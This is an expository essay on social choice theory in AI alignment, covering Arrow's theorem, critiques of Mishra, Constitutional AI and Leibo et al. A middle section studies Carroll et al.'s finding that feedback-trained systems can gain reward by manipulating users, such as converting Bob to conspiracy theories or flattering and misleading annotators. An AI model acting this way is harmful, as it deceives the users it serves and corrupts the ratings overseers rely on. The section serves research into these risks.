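Halpern and colleagues also report a result by Gölz and others on how much benefit a method can lose because it uses only comparisons. The result assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone has the same η, a number that measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. When η is large, even slight preferences look like strong ones. In the worst case, choosing the highest-scoring answer can then give people only about 1/η of the average utility they could have had, or possibly less. Nash learning guarantees about 2/η, and no method that gets one comparison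 from each person can guarantee more. This is an advantage for the lottery, but the theorem assumes the common utility scale rather than deriving it from the comparisons.

### Whether the theorem makes alignment impossible

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) argues that no democratic use of human feedback can align a system with everyone. He applies Arrow's theorem to the annotators and uses Sen's theorem about private spheres to argue that a democratically trained system will always violate some user's private ethical preferences. He recommends that developers publish the voting rules they use and build systems for particular groups of users.

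His examples do not support this well. To show that voting rules disagree, he supposes that 30 per cent of annotators rank three options 1, 2, 3, another 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. He names a winner under majority rule, but the majority preferences form a cycle in which 55 per cent prefer 1 to 2, 75 per cent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 per cent prefer 3 to 1.

His illustration of Sen's theorem has two annotators judging statements about a political party.

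| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | "it's complicated" | "fascist" | "not fascist" |
| Second annotator | "not fascist" | "it's complicated" | "fascist" |

Mishra lets the second annotator decide between "not fascist" and "it's complicated", and ranks "it's complicated" above "fascist". He is mistaken in finding an inconsistency here. The second annotator's own ranking meets every requirement, since the two annotators agree only that "it's complicated" is better than "fascist". Sen's theorem is still true, as the example with Ana's ages showed, but it proves that private spheres conflict with unanimity only for some rankings.

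A better argument for Mishra's conclusion would start from how people use these systems. One model may answer questions on every subject for people all over the world, so its developers can hardly rule out any pattern of disagreement in advance. Most prompts have far more than three possible answers. Independence is also attractive, because the training pool contains particular answers partly by chance, and it seems wrong for the chance inclusion of one answer to affect how the model ranks two others. Nobody wants a dictator or a model that overrides unanimous preferences. If all these conditions matter, every method has a fault that matters, and the developers choose which one their users live with. Two companies could hire annotators with identical opinions and still build models that answer differently, and neither could claim that its method was neutral.

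This argument seems right, but it doesn't show that alignment is impossible. A method can break one of the conditions and still give good answers on the profiles that occur, and people may agree about most prompts. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson from the decades of work since Arrow, which is that to avoid dictators, oligarchs and vetoes when combining rankings, we have to weaken independence, which still leaves many methods. The theorem also has no bearing on the technical half of the problem. A system with only one user would have a dictator in Arrow's sense, and its designers could still fail to make it do what that user wants.

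In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) question whether a society needs a common ranking. They argue that societies work despite lasting disagreement because they have ways of resolving conflicts, and they suspect that aiming for alignment may lead one group to impose its values on others. Buchanan had made a similar objection to Arrow. This objection is a good reason to want systems to behave differently in different communities, but a developer who releases one model with one set of default answers has still made a collective choice.

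Conitzer and colleagues would make that choice explicit. Developers could ask a small jury, rather than one annotator, to rank the answers to a prompt, and combine the jury's rankings by a stated rule before training. Or they could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predicted ratings for a representative sample of the population. They could even combine predicted ratings this way each time a user asks a question.

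Annotators can also misreport their preferences, as McLean feared voters would. Suppose two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the system uses the average, the third person can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If it uses the median, the result is 6 whether that person reports 3 or 0.

### A user whom the system can change

A system that serves only one person avoids disagreements between users, but it still faces disagreements between that person's earlier and later selves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Fernando's pension agreement raised the same question, but Alice's assistant can also affect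 which of her selves will judge it. If its designers trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, it might do best by soothing her worries about her health until she no longer wanted to eat well.

In their simplest case, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and rates the first day of seeing them −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further day of them +100. Suppose that a day without them is worth 0 to Bob both before and after he changes, and that the system runs for three days.

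| Whose ratings count | Show theories every day | Do nothing | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start of each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | show them |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | show them |
| Bob's before the first day | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | do nothing |

Scoring each day by Bob's ratings at the time seems natural, and systems that recommend videos or articles do something similar when they learn from clicks. Under this measure, a system with enough time will always choose to change a user if the change is permanent and leads to a higher average rating than was possible without it. Carroll and colleagues prove this for users with two possible states.

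They compare ordinary training on human feedback to counting Bob's ratings at the end, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads them can get a high score. When Bob's ratings are counted at the end, the system does better by converting him, even if it has only one day.

Counting only Bob's original ratings protects him here, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist and could have changed his mind, it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist. Using only original ratings can even push people away from their original values. In another case, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that uses his original ratings encourages him to become one, although he will hate being a poet once he is one.

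Carroll and colleagues examine five more measures. In Bob's case, the system does nothing if it looks only one day ahead, if it uses the ratings Bob would have had without it, or if it is not allowed to change how his preferences develop. None of these is safe or useful in every case. A system that looks only one day ahead may offer misleading headlines, for instance, because they get clicks today and lose the user's trust only later. The designers could also choose one version of Bob whose ratings always count, but would have to justify that choice.

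The last measure permits a plan only if every self the user could become finds it at least as good as doing nothing. Each possible self therefore has a veto, as each member of the old Polish parliament did. The original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, so the system doesn't show them. But the measure also gives a veto to selves who will never exist, whom Bykvist would deny a vote. It also blocks most useful help, since some possible self will usually object. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight measures either risk harmful influence or are too cautious.

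None of these measures combines rankings, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to them directly. The measure that counts each day's ratings adds up numbers from Bob before and after his conversion, which assumes that the two scales are comparable. If the converted Bob's ratings were a tenth as large, the total over three days would be −80, and the system would leave him alone. Even if the scales were comparable, the numbers wouldn't show which changes are good for a person. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems welcome. For example, Bob might be a boy who hates reading until his teacher persuades him to finish a book.

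### Several influences in one system

A system may also have to reconcile standards that its designers gave it. Constitutional AI, a method that Yuntao Bai and colleagues published in 2022, uses a written list of principles. The language model revises its own answers, and each revision is guided by one principle drawn at random from the list. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters instead. The system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately, and then learn how to combine the ratings.

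If the designers put all the ratings on one scale, the system can add them up, but the designers have then decided how much each principle counts. Adding them up also does not solve every problem. Pitis proved that combining objectives with different discount factors requires a reward that depends on the past.

Leibo and colleagues most directly apply Steedman and Krause's argument to AI research. They model a person as something like a language model, which completes patterns learned from experience. In their model, a person's memories of approval and disapproval produce many influences on behaviour, such as those of family, profession or religion. Each influence corresponds to a ranking of the person's options, and the person chooses by combining these rankings.

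They deny that the influences can be measured on a common scale. For example, someone may belong to both a whisky club and a religious group that forbids alcohol. The religious group is indifferent between brands of whisky, while the club prefers the smoky ones, and nothing determines how much of the club's approval would make up for the religious group's disapproval. In their view, people follow one group in some situations and the other elsewhere, rather than weighing the two against each other.

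This affects how they read Arrow's conditions. They call a person in whom one influence is a dictator a "fanatic", a term from Steedman and Krause. They readily give up independence, since psychologists have often found that adding a third option can reverse a person's preference between two others. The theorem doesn't trouble them because they never expected people to be fully consistent.

In their example of a cycle, a person is choosing a holiday. Concern for health favours the beach over the mountains, love of adventure favours the mountains over a city, and curiosity favours the city over the beach. Each pair of options brings a different influence to mind, and that influence decides, with no counting of votes. Ana considered the same division of labour for her three ages, and it fails to give an ordering for the same reason. If all three holidays are on offer at once, a language model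 assigns a probability to each, which puts them in order, so the cycle appears only across separate questions.

The holiday example is only an illustration, and a cycle in a language model's answers would not by itself show that the model combines several influences. Leibo and colleagues note that people and language models both tend to favour options at the beginning or end of a list. Suppose a model always picks the first option it reads. If it is asked to choose between beach and mountains, then mountains and city, then city and beach, its choices will form a cycle without any conflict of values.

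In a fair test, researchers would ask the model each question many times, with the options in both orders. If the model's answers depended on the order, the cycles would disappear once the researchers averaged over both orders. If the model answered at random, the cycles would run equally often in both directions and would rarely recur when the researchers repeated the questions. If it followed the majority of several criteria, the cycles would recur and would run in the predicted direction, as those of May's students did.

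Even a stable cycle would not show where the influences came from. The model might be combining criteria such as health and adventure each time it answers, or it might have learned from many people who each have a consistent ranking but whose majority preferences form a cycle. To tell these apart, researchers could change how the holidays compare on one criterion, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and check whether the answers change as expected if the model is using that criterion.

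Leibo and colleagues also describe how an actor can learn only part of the rankings it has to combine. Their example is a person who is a communist, a Christian, a cowboy and a computational biologist. Two of these groups rank three actions in the order 1, 2, 3, and the other two rank them 3, 2, 1. Action 2 would be an obvious compromise, since all four groups rank it second. But people usually mention only what they think best, so the person hears two groups recommend action 1 and two recommend action 3, and never learns where they rank action 2.
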